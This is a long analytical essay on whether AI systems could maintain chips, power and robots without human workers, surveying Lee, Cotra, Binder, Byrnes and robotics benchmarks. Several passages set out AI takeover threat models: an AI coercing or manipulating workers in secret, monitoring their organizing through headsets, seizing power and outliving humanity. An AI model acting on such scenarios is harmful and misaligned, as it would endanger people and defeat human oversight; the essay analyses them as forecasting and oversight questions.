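The AIs might not need to keep existing plants until they wore out, which could take a long time. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AGI arrived and double again two years later. Plants from before AGI would then provide at most a quarter of the supply. The AIs could abandon the old plants if the new power stations, mines and fabs suited robots and formed a complete supply chain.

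### The jobs that would resist

Even with all this redesign, Binder expects that robots will be unable to do some jobs for a while, such as routing flexible cable. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape wires, but none can lay out a complete wire harness, the branching bundle that connects the electrical parts of a car. The wires have no fixed shape and nearly every harness is different, so manufacturers have found it cheaper to employ people. Binder hopes that models that have become good at predicting motion in video will help.

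Harnesses are a small part of industry, but they matter here because robots contain bundles of wire too. Unless designers found a way to avoid using them, robots would have to master one of the jobs Binder considers hardest before they could build more robots.

The other task that is hard to automate is working by feel. A technician may have to plug in a connector behind a flange or turn a fastener deep inside a cabinet, where neither a person nor a camera can see. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, and Binder thinks automation may lag longest here. He is less worried about jobs that need a hard push. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could brace itself by clamping in place.

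He guesses that a few percent of the work would be impossible to automate today and a larger share would be awkward. He expects both shares to shrink as sensors improve and companies build plants for robots from the start.

### When nobody is there to fill the gaps

These percentages look more exact than they are. Binder decided which activities count as manual, and another researcher might sort them differently. His weighting could also understate manual work. As he describes it, an electrician with ten listed activities, four of them manual, counts as 40 percent manual even if those four take up most of the day. The tables also cover American industry, but TSMC makes the chips AI companies depend on mainly in Taiwan, so the data may barely reflect the unusual jobs in its fabs.

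A more serious difficulty is that the 6 percent figure measures how much repair work there is, not how much other work depends on it. If robots did everything except repair, production would continue almost normally until machines began to break, and then one after another would stop. Repair's share of work might also grow, because hundreds of millions of robots would need repairs that today's job data barely include.

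The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a similar effect in their work on automation. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so the weakest ones limit total output. When they held the set of automated tasks fixed in their model of past growth, productivity rose far more slowly, even though machines kept improving at the tasks they already did.

Binder has a good answer as long as people are around. If robots can do nineteen tasks in twenty, the workers they displace can move to the twentieth, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of labor. He expects that someone will have automated that task too by then. Even people without training could help if AI directed them. He also accepts that employing people may remain cheaper for some repairs on old equipment, which is close to what Lee predicts.

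None of this helps an AI whose human workers have died, because multiplying the workforce by twenty achieves nothing when no workers are left. Anything that depends on the twentieth task will stop once the stockpiles run out. Binder's argument is about how fast industry could expand after AGI, so it supports Cotra's view that robots could do nearly all the work soon afterward, but it doesn't establish that they could do all of it.

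In one respect, though, survival is easier than growth. An AI with no alternative would keep a robot that took three days to do a one-hour repair, even though a company wouldn't. Its hardware would keep running as long as the robots fixed faults faster than new faults appeared. It could also give up products it didn't need, or scrap a machine it couldn't mend. An essential job that its robots couldn't do and that it couldn't design around would stop it. Binder's list suggests where to look for such a job, but he hasn't traced the supply chain of an AI chip closely enough to say whether one exists.

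The ten-year date is less certain than the trend toward robots taking over. If AGI arrived around 2030 and building the robots and factories took several years, Cotra's ten years would be just about long enough. If AGI arrived in 2036, many more robots would already be at work, as Binder notes, but it would be too late for her forecast unless self-sufficiency followed almost at once. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The same is true of robots replacing the last human workers.

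### What Cotra would watch

Over the next two or three years, Cotra would check whether her forecast is on track by looking first at robot hands. She would like to see graphs of how quickly they are improving and how many humanoid robots companies are making. If the hands are still poor, she wants to know whether engineers could build an excellent one for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, her date looks much less likely.

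Cotra would also follow the software that controls robots. In 2025 Google DeepMind released videos of general-purpose robots coping with small disturbances around them. She expects that technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would set a later date for the robot route.

She also considers another route that would not show up in these signs. A superintelligent AI might skip humanoids by directing laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee disagrees with her about how quickly even a very intelligent AI could discover such a technology.

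Cotra's proposed map of the AI supply chain would provide another sign. If she is right, machines should take over more of the work at TSMC and in power production within a few years. Unlike Lee, she doesn't mind whether they are humanoids or specialized machines. But Binder's figures show how the overall percentage of work automated could mislead her. It could pass 90 percent through paperwork, driving, inspection and routine production alone, while people still did every difficult repair. She would learn more by separately counting the breakdowns resolved without hands-on human work.

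## The case that far fewer hands would be enough

An AI might not need machines that can do the jobs people do today, so Lee and Binder may both be using the wrong test when they ask how soon machines could do them. It might manage with untrained people if it told them what to do at every step. It might also start with two robots and build more from scrap, or skip ordinary robots and use machines the size of bacteria.

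The people who raise these possibilities are arguing about how much an AI would depend on human workers. None of them has shown that an AI could do any of this.

### People as hands for an AI

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, predicts that AI will probably transform manual work by guiding human workers before robot factories arrive, because this requires better AI but no better robots. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. The AI would also use the recordings to find better ways of running whole factories. It could coordinate many people on a complicated project and change the plan as they worked.

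They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. Advice from the AI would make the average worker about twice as productive, roughly matching the best workers in a firm today. Better planning would make the average firm about three times as productive, matching today's top firms. The number of manual workers would also double as people who had lost office jobs moved into physical work.

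Only the gains from advice and planning reduce the number of people needed for a given amount of work, and together they would let one person do the work of six. If today's AI systems depend on 30 million people, which would fit Cotra's guess of tens of millions, they would still need 5 million with that advice and planning. Robots would have to do nearly all the remaining work to bring the number down to thousands.

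Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He thought hands would probably be the scarcest thing in a world full of capable AI. Even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. For illustration, he supposed that hand movements make up 10 percent of work. If an AI did the looking and deciding, an untrained person could do a skilled job by wearing a smartphone on a headset and following instructions, and the world already has billions of smartphones.

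Shulman estimated the possible gain by comparing incomes. The average person worldwide earned around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries could earn more than $100,000, so he saw room for a five- to tenfold rise in productivity. But workers in poor countries also have worse tools, and Shulman acknowledged that he was ignoring the time it would take to build better ones.

Neither estimate comes from watching an AI direct beginners through real repairs. An AI could tell a beginner which bolt to turn, but the beginner might still need practice to learn how tight it should feel. Shulman's 10 percent also doesn't mean that a tenth of the workforce would be enough, because a technician who uses her hands for six minutes in every hour can't spend the rest of that hour working at a mine on another continent.

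In both accounts this stage is temporary, and people spend it building the robots that replace them. Shulman suggested converting car factories to build robots, and thought robots could exceed the combined physical work of human arms and legs in less than a year. After that, he expected people to become a nuisance in industry because, for example, they shed skin cells in clean rooms and take up tools and materials that robots would use better. This argument answers Lee's view that owners will keep a person for the last 1 percent of a job, but only once robots can do that last 1 percent.

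### Thousands of people or tens of millions

The dispute between Cotra and Lee over whether an AI population would need thousands of people or tens of millions seems to be partly a misunderstanding. Lee gave his figure of tens of millions before Cotra had explained that she meant only the jobs left once millions of robots were at work, so it isn't a direct estimate for the economy she had in mind. After her explanation, he still found thousands implausible but was much less sure what the right number was.

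Lee and Cotra also seem to be counting the needs of different societies. Lee had in mind a modern civilization, with its many products and all the materials that go into them. Cotra was thinking of an AI population "of reasonable size", but didn't say how large. AIs themselves wouldn't need restaurants or schools, but any people they kept would need food, water and medicine. A few thousand people could live for years on stored supplies, while a workforce of tens of millions would need much of the ordinary economy to support it.

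Because the work is scattered, as Lee points out, the number of workers needed depends on the number of sites. Cotra's figure of thousands of workers would therefore be more plausible if the AIs could abandon most of those sites. An AI population that needed only a little copper might run one mine instead of the hundreds the world runs now, but it would have no backup mine.

Lee also pointed out that the fewer robots an AI needs, the less reliable they have to be. If a thousand humanoid bodies were enough, he said, an AI could use robots that broke down once a week and constantly repair or replace them. That would mean about 140 breakdowns a day, compared with more than 4 million for a fleet of 30 million. The same share of robots would be out of action, but a warehouse of spare parts could keep the small fleet running for years, while the large one would need an industry to support it.

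### Control without independence

Ajeya Cotra warns that an AI that needed millions of workers might still be in charge of them. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly distinguishes ruling people, which an AI could do without robots, from ruling a world without people, which would require machinery that worked independently of them.

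An AI that needs human workers therefore has a reason to keep people alive, but much less reason to leave them free. Human rulers have always depended on others to grow their food. Essential workers can threaten to stop working, but only if enough of them act together, and an AI that directed them through headsets could listen to them organizing.

If an AI manipulated or coerced people into building what it lacked, it might do so in secret, as in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. But Cotra thinks people could watch for signs of it. An AI that tried to seize power while it still needed human workers would have to take steps to reduce that need, and some of those steps might be visible.

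### Two robots and a scrapyard

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a much smaller starting point in an online discussion. He imagined that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving behind an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely, as a human teleoperator would. With each additional chip and solar cell they scavenge, the robots can run another copy of the AI, and each robot they build from salvaged parts gives the AIs another body. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

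If every robot built another each round and kept working, two robots would become about a thousand after nine rounds and a million after nineteen. Byrnes agreed that a single robot wouldn't get much done. Another participant noted that a factory might contain a thousand robots, which would make it much easier to start.

Von Neumann worked on the mathematics of machines that copy themselves. Arthur Burks published that work in 1966, after von Neumann's death, according to the introduction to Marinko's *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). Marinko was writing about spacecraft that would copy themselves as they spread among the stars. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), he recalls arguing that the processes needed to make such machines limit them more than physics does. Byrnes's scenario has the same difficulty. No law of physics prevents two robots from building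 a third, but they would have to make or find every part.

Byrnes's critics raised electricity first. One said that power generators would fail within weeks or months and that the AI would have power for two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He agreed that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. The critic then accepted that an AI with independent solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. The critic may have conceded too much, since powering one chip is far easier than powering the furnaces and factories that the AIs would eventually need.

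Another participant thought the robots and panels would wear out long before the AIs could make new chips. Byrnes agreed that chips were the more likely problem. Rooftop panels should last 25 to 30 years and would probably still work fairly well after that, whereas AI Impacts estimated that graphics processors last only five to seven years. He suspected that at least one type of solar cell would be straightforward to make compared with chips.

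On chips, Byrnes answered that people have chosen manufacturing methods to reduce costs at an enormous scale, and an AI might prefer simpler ones. Advanced fabs print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Robots could instead build machines that draw the patterns with an electron beam. These would be much slower and would need more equipment for the same output, but he thinks the underlying technology is much simpler. Even if he is right, the robots would still need pure silicon and a way to do all the other steps in making a chip.

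One participant raised a different objection. He or she suspected that each generation of improvised robots would be less reliable and less precise than the one before, and that building them would wear out the originals. After a few generations, the robots might be too clumsy to build anything. Byrnes's points about solar power and simpler chips don't address this.

The loss isn't inevitable, however. Human industry progressed from hand tools to chip factories, so people must have used cruder tools to make better ones, though it took centuries and a great many workers. Robots could also avoid some of the problem by salvaging factory-made parts. A salvaged motor is as precise as its wear allows, whoever installs it, so the robots would only need to assemble good parts until those ran out. Their hands would have to be good enough to remove the parts undamaged and fit them together accurately.

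Byrnes doesn't expect the AIs to run out of usable chips before they can make more, because he believes human-level intelligence needs far less computing power than some people assume. He accepted that they might run out if controlling one robot in real time always took something like 10,000 high-quality GPUs, as some people seem to think. Another participant guessed that the chips in a self-driving car would be about enough to run a robot. Byrnes also discusses powerful AI on modest hardware in *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 post subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement".

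A proposal for industry on the Moon gives some idea of how ambitious Byrnes's start is. Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a plan to send 8 tonnes of equipment there as a "seed factory" of robots that could almost copy themselves, in the hope that industry in space would grow to millions of tonnes within a few decades. People on Earth could operate the robots at first. Byrnes's two robots would have billions of abandoned machines to salvage, which the Moon lacks, but nobody could send them a missing part.

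Most of the premises in Byrnes's thought experiment are empirical, and nobody in the discussion cited a test of them. They concern how many chips such an AI would need, whether robots could build working robots from scrap, how quickly quality would fall and whether a simpler way of making chips would work. Engineers could test part of this now by operating two robots in a scrapyard and trying to build a third with them. Success would be good evidence that today's robot bodies can do this kind of work. If the engineers failed, a cleverer operator might still manage it, but anyone relying on the scenario would have to explain how.

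### Machines the size of bacteria

Robots take a long time to copy partly because they are large. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought point out that small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. A small object has more surface for its weight, so it can take in material more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect industry to move toward smaller and smaller machines after it has fully automated physical labor. The last stage they foresee is nanotechnology, in which very small machines can build a wide range of things.

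The laboratory route Cotra considers would reach something like this stage without first creating an economy full of robots. She also speculates that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

She won't call this route very unlikely, because nobody knows how quickly an AI far more intelligent than the best human scientists could discover radically new technology. Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that living things already reproduce at these speeds, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss. The open question is whether anyone could design machines that do the same and also do useful work.

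Lee doesn't rule it out either, but he thinks something so different from steel and plastic could take decades to develop. Intelligence may also help only so much in laboratory work, since even a brilliant experimenter has to wait for results. Neither he nor Cotra can settle this from experience, because nobody has seen a superintelligent AI do research.

Shulman described several practical difficulties. Bacteria that divide every 20 to 60 minutes need plenty of food and ideal conditions, and something has to provide both. Cyanobacteria get their energy from sunlight, but even the fastest take about a day to double. They also float in water, which makes it hard to supply them with materials and collect what they produce.

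Replacing computer chips with biological brains is a separate problem. Shulman said that brains grow with partly random connections and have no port through which an AI could copy in a file. A new chip can run an existing AI as soon as someone loads it, whereas a newly grown brain would have to learn everything from scratch. Biological machines might therefore replace human hands but still leave the AIs dependent on chip factories, unless the machines could also make chips.

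The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed non-biological machines that would build with individual molecules and might avoid some of these limits. Scientists dispute whether such machines would work. Shulman would bet that technology can surpass biology in important ways, but he prefers not to rely on that because he thinks he can reach many of the same conclusions by assuming less controversial technology.

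In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says an AI would probably begin by getting people to do things for it, because that would be quick and easy. It would then try to build something faster than human workers, and he cites Drexler's book *Nanosystems* for how it might do so. Once it had the tiny factories the book describes, it would no longer need people. Even in this scenario, the AI depends at first on human hands and on laboratories and power plants that other people keep running.

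### Where the three views part

The disagreement between Lee, Cotra and those who would begin with fewer hands comes down to four questions.

*How skilled do the hands have to be?* Lee thinks today's robot hands are too crude, while Cotra suspects that better control would make existing robot bodies much more useful. Byrnes's scenario requires especially skilled hands, because his robots must take apart unfamiliar machines and build new ones before they have a workshop. An AI that directs people avoids this problem, because people already have good hands.

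Lee expects that there will still be scattered tasks only a person can do, while Binder expects engineers to eliminate most of them through redesign. A small AI population could avoid much of the work by giving up products it didn't need, but it would still have to power, cool and eventually replace its chips.

A company can send a broken robot back to its maker, but AIs relying on salvage would have to repair it with whatever they could find, and the chips they run on would be aging too. Short-lived robots would therefore be a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument than for Cotra's, because Cotra expects a working industry to be in place before the people are gone.

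Byrnes asks how many robots it would take to begin, and starts with two. Cotra asks how many could sustain an AI civilization, and speaks of millions. Lee asks how many could replace human workers at a reasonable cost, and speaks of 100 million to a billion. A fleet large enough to begin could still be much too small to make its own chips before the salvaged ones failed.

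## Whether hands or control software hold robots back

When a robot fumbles a connector, the cause may be a poor hand or poor control. Lee mostly blames the hand, while Cotra suspects the control. Hands would take longer to fix, because someone has to design, build and fit each new one.

### From camera image to movement

Fixed, programmed motions don't work for a cable that hangs a little differently each time. Epoch AI finds that every leading company now uses a robot foundation model, a large, broadly trained neural network, for harder jobs like this.

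Many of these models began as vision-language models, which can describe a photograph. Their training already provides some information about what a plug is and what people do with one. Engineers train them further on recordings of robots at work until they can produce movements, which makes them vision-language-action models. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, introduced one called π0.7 in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a Google language model of four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with a network of 860 million parameters that generates the motions.

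Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes how the parts of a robot's control system work together. When someone gives the robot a job, one part breaks it into short steps, such as opening a drawer. Another part can generate a picture of how things should look at the end of the step. The controller uses the step, the picture, and current and earlier camera images to produce commands for the robot's joints or gripper. It adjusts as the robot moves and new images arrive.

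Most of the training recordings come from people. In the usual method, which the roboticist Benjie Holson describes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, an operator controls a robot remotely, often by moving a second copy of it by hand while the first one follows. The operator does a task that takes 10 to 30 seconds and repeats it hundreds of times. Training adjusts the network until its commands, given the same camera images, come close to the operator's.

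A model that only copies people will rarely outdo them, so companies also let robots practice. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues condense a large model's representation of a scene into a short list of numbers and train two small networks on it. One proposes movements and the other estimates how well they will turn out. Because these networks are small, they can learn from a few hours of practice on a real robot. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence tried this on the last millimeter of four jobs: driving a tiny screw into a robot arm, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a power cord. The company reports that practice improved all four, including plugging in cables, which data center technicians do every day.

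Researchers still disagree about the best starting point for training robots. According to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, the company Generalist trains its models from scratch on data from wearable devices, because it thinks ideas picked up from the web may do more harm than good. Broad training of some kind does seem to help. Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model adapted to each task did at least as well as single-task models on nearly every task.

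### What robots can do so far

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on a five-step scale. They left out robots that follow a script or have a person at the controls, and judged each task by the best robot they could find, whatever its shape.

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
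| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
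| Production deployment | Commercial use of proven economic value | Picking warehouse items, maneuvering underwater |

Three of the four tasks in real use are mainly navigation. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot whose movements are off by 10 centimeters can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass.

The PC task is the one most like repairing a server. A robot has to connect at least three types of cable in and around a standard desktop case, and the computer then has to start. No robot has attempted the whole job. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and removed them. Another research team's robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids attach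 connectors on flexible cables to battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. All these robots worked on ports they could reach easily. Inside a case, a robot would have to fit its hand into a narrow space and guide the cable around other parts, often without a clear view.

Furniture assembly tests whether a robot can follow a long plan with tools and varied parts, which many repairs also require. The best attempt Rivière and Denain found was a robot in Berkeley that holds shelf planks in position while a person puts in the screws. It works with only one type of plank, and the last plank had handles added to make it easier to grip.

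Robots have done better at inserting small objects. One put earphones into their charging case and corrected them when they were misaligned. ByteDance's robot threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83 percent success, but takes about five times as long as a person. A robot from Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that particular lock.

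Warehouse picking is much further along. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves thousands of kinds of goods, including soft bags of candy, at close to human speed. In interviews, roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent, but these figures are not published measurements. When Vulcan can't handle an item, it calls for a person.

Picking took a long time to become this reliable, as *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In 2015, researchers collected 700 hours of grasping attempts and reached 80 percent accuracy. Companies later reached 99 percent by letting rows of arms practice for months. Getting to 99.99 percent was almost as hard, and items the robots hadn't seen before kept pushing the rate back down. This resembles the difficulty of Lee's last 1 percent, even though picking is much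 simpler than repair.

Speed is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI finds that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people but can work 20 hours a day. A robot working at a third of human speed would therefore do almost seven hours of human work a day, roughly a full shift, while one working at a tenth would do two hours. Many repairs can wait a few hours, but a slow robot would be costly wherever a single fault stops a whole factory.

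Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer to new tasks and places. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have adapted to one task in one place, and they advise readers to assume it can't do more unless someone has shown that it can. Laundry and tidying are the main exceptions among the household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Warehouse robots need little transfer because owners can arrange the building around them, and a company building a new data center could do the same. This would be much harder in an old power plant, where few repairs are alike.

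Two months after Epoch AI's review, Physical Intelligence reported better transfer. Its engineers asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task they had recorded no demonstrations of. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when someone talked it through each step. The engineers then used that coaching to train the part of the system that plans the steps, so that the robot could do them without help. They later searched the training data and found only two of their own recordings with an air fryer, in which a robot pushed the basket shut or moved it, along with some material from a public collection.

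If coaching in words works for repairs too, an AI that understood a machine could teach robots to maintain it without hundreds of demonstrations. But air fryers are designed to be easy to use, and a mistake in cooking a sweet potato does little harm.

More people can now test how far this transfer goes. On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets robot owners upload their own recordings, adapt the company's latest models and use them to control their own robots. The controller runs in the cloud, so a robot using it would stop working if the data center or network connection failed. AIs that had to maintain their own hardware would need controllers that kept running during the faults the robots were repairing.

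### The missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that better training of this sort won't give robots human skill, because the recordings leave out touch, which matters most. Software learned to transcribe speech from huge numbers of recordings, he writes, but only after engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound signal a telephone listener needs. Machine learning on images and text also built on older ways of capturing both and sending them to someone far away. Nobody has learned to record touch, store it and play it back to another person.

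He then argues that skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. People also sense force through their muscles and tendons, and many jobs involve the elbows, legs or feet as well as the hands.

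Brooks cites two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, turns one clumsily in her fingers and takes about four times as long to light it.

The videos show how much fingertip touch helps, but she still lit the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person would be fairly typical of those in Epoch AI's review, and fast enough for many repairs. She had advantages over a robot, however, because she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had spent her life learning to use it with full sensation.

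Brooks concludes that robots can't learn dexterity from video alone, however much companies collect. He singles out Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure, which planned to train their robots on recordings of people's hands. He also doubts that a robot should learn to go directly from what it senses to its next movement. People often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and he thinks researchers have yet to work out how a machine could learn to do both. He thinks a humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years from making a profit.

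Brooks has a commercial interest in this question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and some investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids. But the data he says is missing could be collected. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has built a glove with a robot hand mounted about 10 centimeters from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving her own and feels some of the resistance at its joints, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. Figure has since added touch sensing too. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter, quotes the company's claim that touch sensors and cameras in the palms help its latest system with dexterous work.

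### Fifteen tasks meant to defeat cameras and pincers

In September 2025 Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, published 15 challenges for humanoids, with bronze, silver and gold medals. He chose jobs that he thought existing methods couldn't do. Brooks cited the list as evidence of how far robots had to go. He also cited Holson's complaints that operators couldn't feel what the robot touched and could do little with its fingers except open and close them.

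Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had done 11 out of 15 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*. Its robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. They spread peanut butter, turned a sock inside out, used a key and washed a greasy pan. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

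The cameras seem to make up for some of the missing touch. Physical Intelligence mounts them on the robot's wrists, close to the gripper. When the robot presses a knife against bread, the cameras show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and Holson says the robot judges the force from that. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that engineers collected less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. They gave the same data to an ordinary vision-language model that had never trained on robots, and it didn't complete any of the tasks.

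This is good evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, because some jobs that two experienced roboticists thought needed a sense of touch turned out not to need one. It doesn't show that cameras are enough for repair work. Repairs can involve starting a screw behind a panel, where the robot's own hand would block the camera, and a bolt can be dangerously tight without looking any different. In mid-2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues put force-dependent jobs, such as starting a screw on the correct thread, at the top level of their scale of robot autonomy, the only level still confined to research. But they consider it inevitable that general-purpose robots will one day do any task accurately.

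The robots were also unreliable. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52 percent, and says it hadn't tried to get the rate as high as possible. If failures did no damage and every attempt had the same chance, a robot could keep trying and succeed within five attempts about 97 percent of the time. A repair that required five such tasks in a row, with only one attempt at each, would succeed just 4 percent of the time:

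0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.04

If a robot succeeded at each task 99 percent of the time, the same repair would work 95 percent of the time. A robot's usefulness for repairs therefore depends partly on whether its mistakes are harmless. It can try again with a sock, but perhaps not with a connector whose pins it has bent.

Getting robots to transfer skills to new conditions may be harder. Holson warned in Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different sock, on a different table or under different lighting. He said each step toward handling more variety seems to need about ten times as much data, so days of recording turn into weeks or months. He has nevertheless shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told Scientific American that people see a machine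 do one thing well and wrongly assume it has a person's general competence.

### Putting a person at the controls

The teleoperation test that Binder applied to factory grippers also works for other jobs. If a skilled person can do the job by operating the robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough and the limit is its software.

When a robot learns a task from demonstrations, an operator has already used its hardware to do the task at least once. Before Physical Intelligence's model could learn to spread peanut butter, for example, an operator had to do it with the same gripper. The model's failures on that task are therefore mostly failures of control, although the company doesn't report how often its operators failed too. The hardware did limit the robot in two of the gold-medal tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it couldn't peel an orange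 without a metal tool.

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence take the same view of robotics as a whole. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they say a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware, holds robots back. They and their host have a stake in this being true, because Physical Intelligence sells the intelligence and Sequoia has invested in the company.

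In one experiment, Physical Intelligence compared people with its π0.7 software on the same machine, a pair of heavy industrial arms that have imprecise grippers and are awkward to control. The company had never recorded these arms folding laundry. The human operators were experts with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation practice, and they had folded laundry with a smaller robot but never with these arms. When the operators and π0.7 each tried it for the first time, their success rates matched.

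On that job, the software matched a skilled person's first attempt, but it may still have been worse than the same person after a week of practice. If practiced operators folded much better, the software would still have much room to improve; otherwise, the arms would be the limit. The same comparison would be useful for work on a server tray or a pump seal.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. An operator may fail to seat a plug because the controls don't let her feel it, even though the robot has force sensors that a program could read directly. Teleoperation can make a robot's body seem less capable than it is. A better interface, like MIT's glove, would make the test fairer and produce better training data.

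Success at a household task shows that a robot's body is strong enough for that task, but such tasks demand little strength. A gripper that can fold towels may be far too weak to free a seized bolt. Brooks says nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The two-fingered gripper, developed in the 1960s, is still the dominant kind. Holson's tasks suggest that it can do far more than expected, so robots may not need the fragile human-like hand for much of their work.

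One success also doesn't show how long the robot's body will last. An operator who uses a robot to replace a fan today can't tell from that whether its gripper will still close properly after 10,000 replacements. Lee doubts the durability of robot hands as well as their dexterity, so no single demonstration could fully resolve his doubts.

### Language models at the controls

Cotra expects AI with much greater general intelligence to become good at physical work too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how far this is already happening. In August 2025 it asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same jobs to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered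 the first instructions and approved the model's commands.

Opus 4.7 needed under 10 minutes in total for the four tasks that both teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. But the model failed at the final step, because it could get the robot behind the ball and knock it but could not steer the ball back. People using the ordinary controller had managed that after some practice, so the robot's body was evidently adequate. A researcher with more experience in robotics also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the fault was in the model's control software.

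Ilie and colleagues point out that the improvement over the previous summer came without any special effort to make Claude better at robotics. That supports Cotra's expectation, although the gains were in writing software for a robot that could already walk.

In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested control itself, mostly in simulation, in *Claude plays robotics*. They compared several ways of connecting a language model to a robot. The model could choose the forces or movements directly, write a program to choose them, train a new controller by trial and error, or instruct a pretrained controller.

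Models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's movements directly. They used camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors to control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5 percent of the tasks, and several completed none. A humanoid with 29 joints was harder still, and no model could get it to stand up from the floor, even by writing a program.

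The legged robots did this badly even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models chose each action. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and current language models need several seconds for each one. Binder anticipated this difficulty when he assigned fast, delicate movements to smaller models. An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while the model computes its next move, so slowness can't explain most of the arms' failures.

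The models struggled partly because they couldn't tell exactly where things were. The researchers gave them a cursor that they could place on the camera image to identify an object and find its distance. With the cursor, the success rate of the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6 percent to 32 percent on ten arm tasks. Depth maps, which contain similar information for the whole image at once, made little difference.

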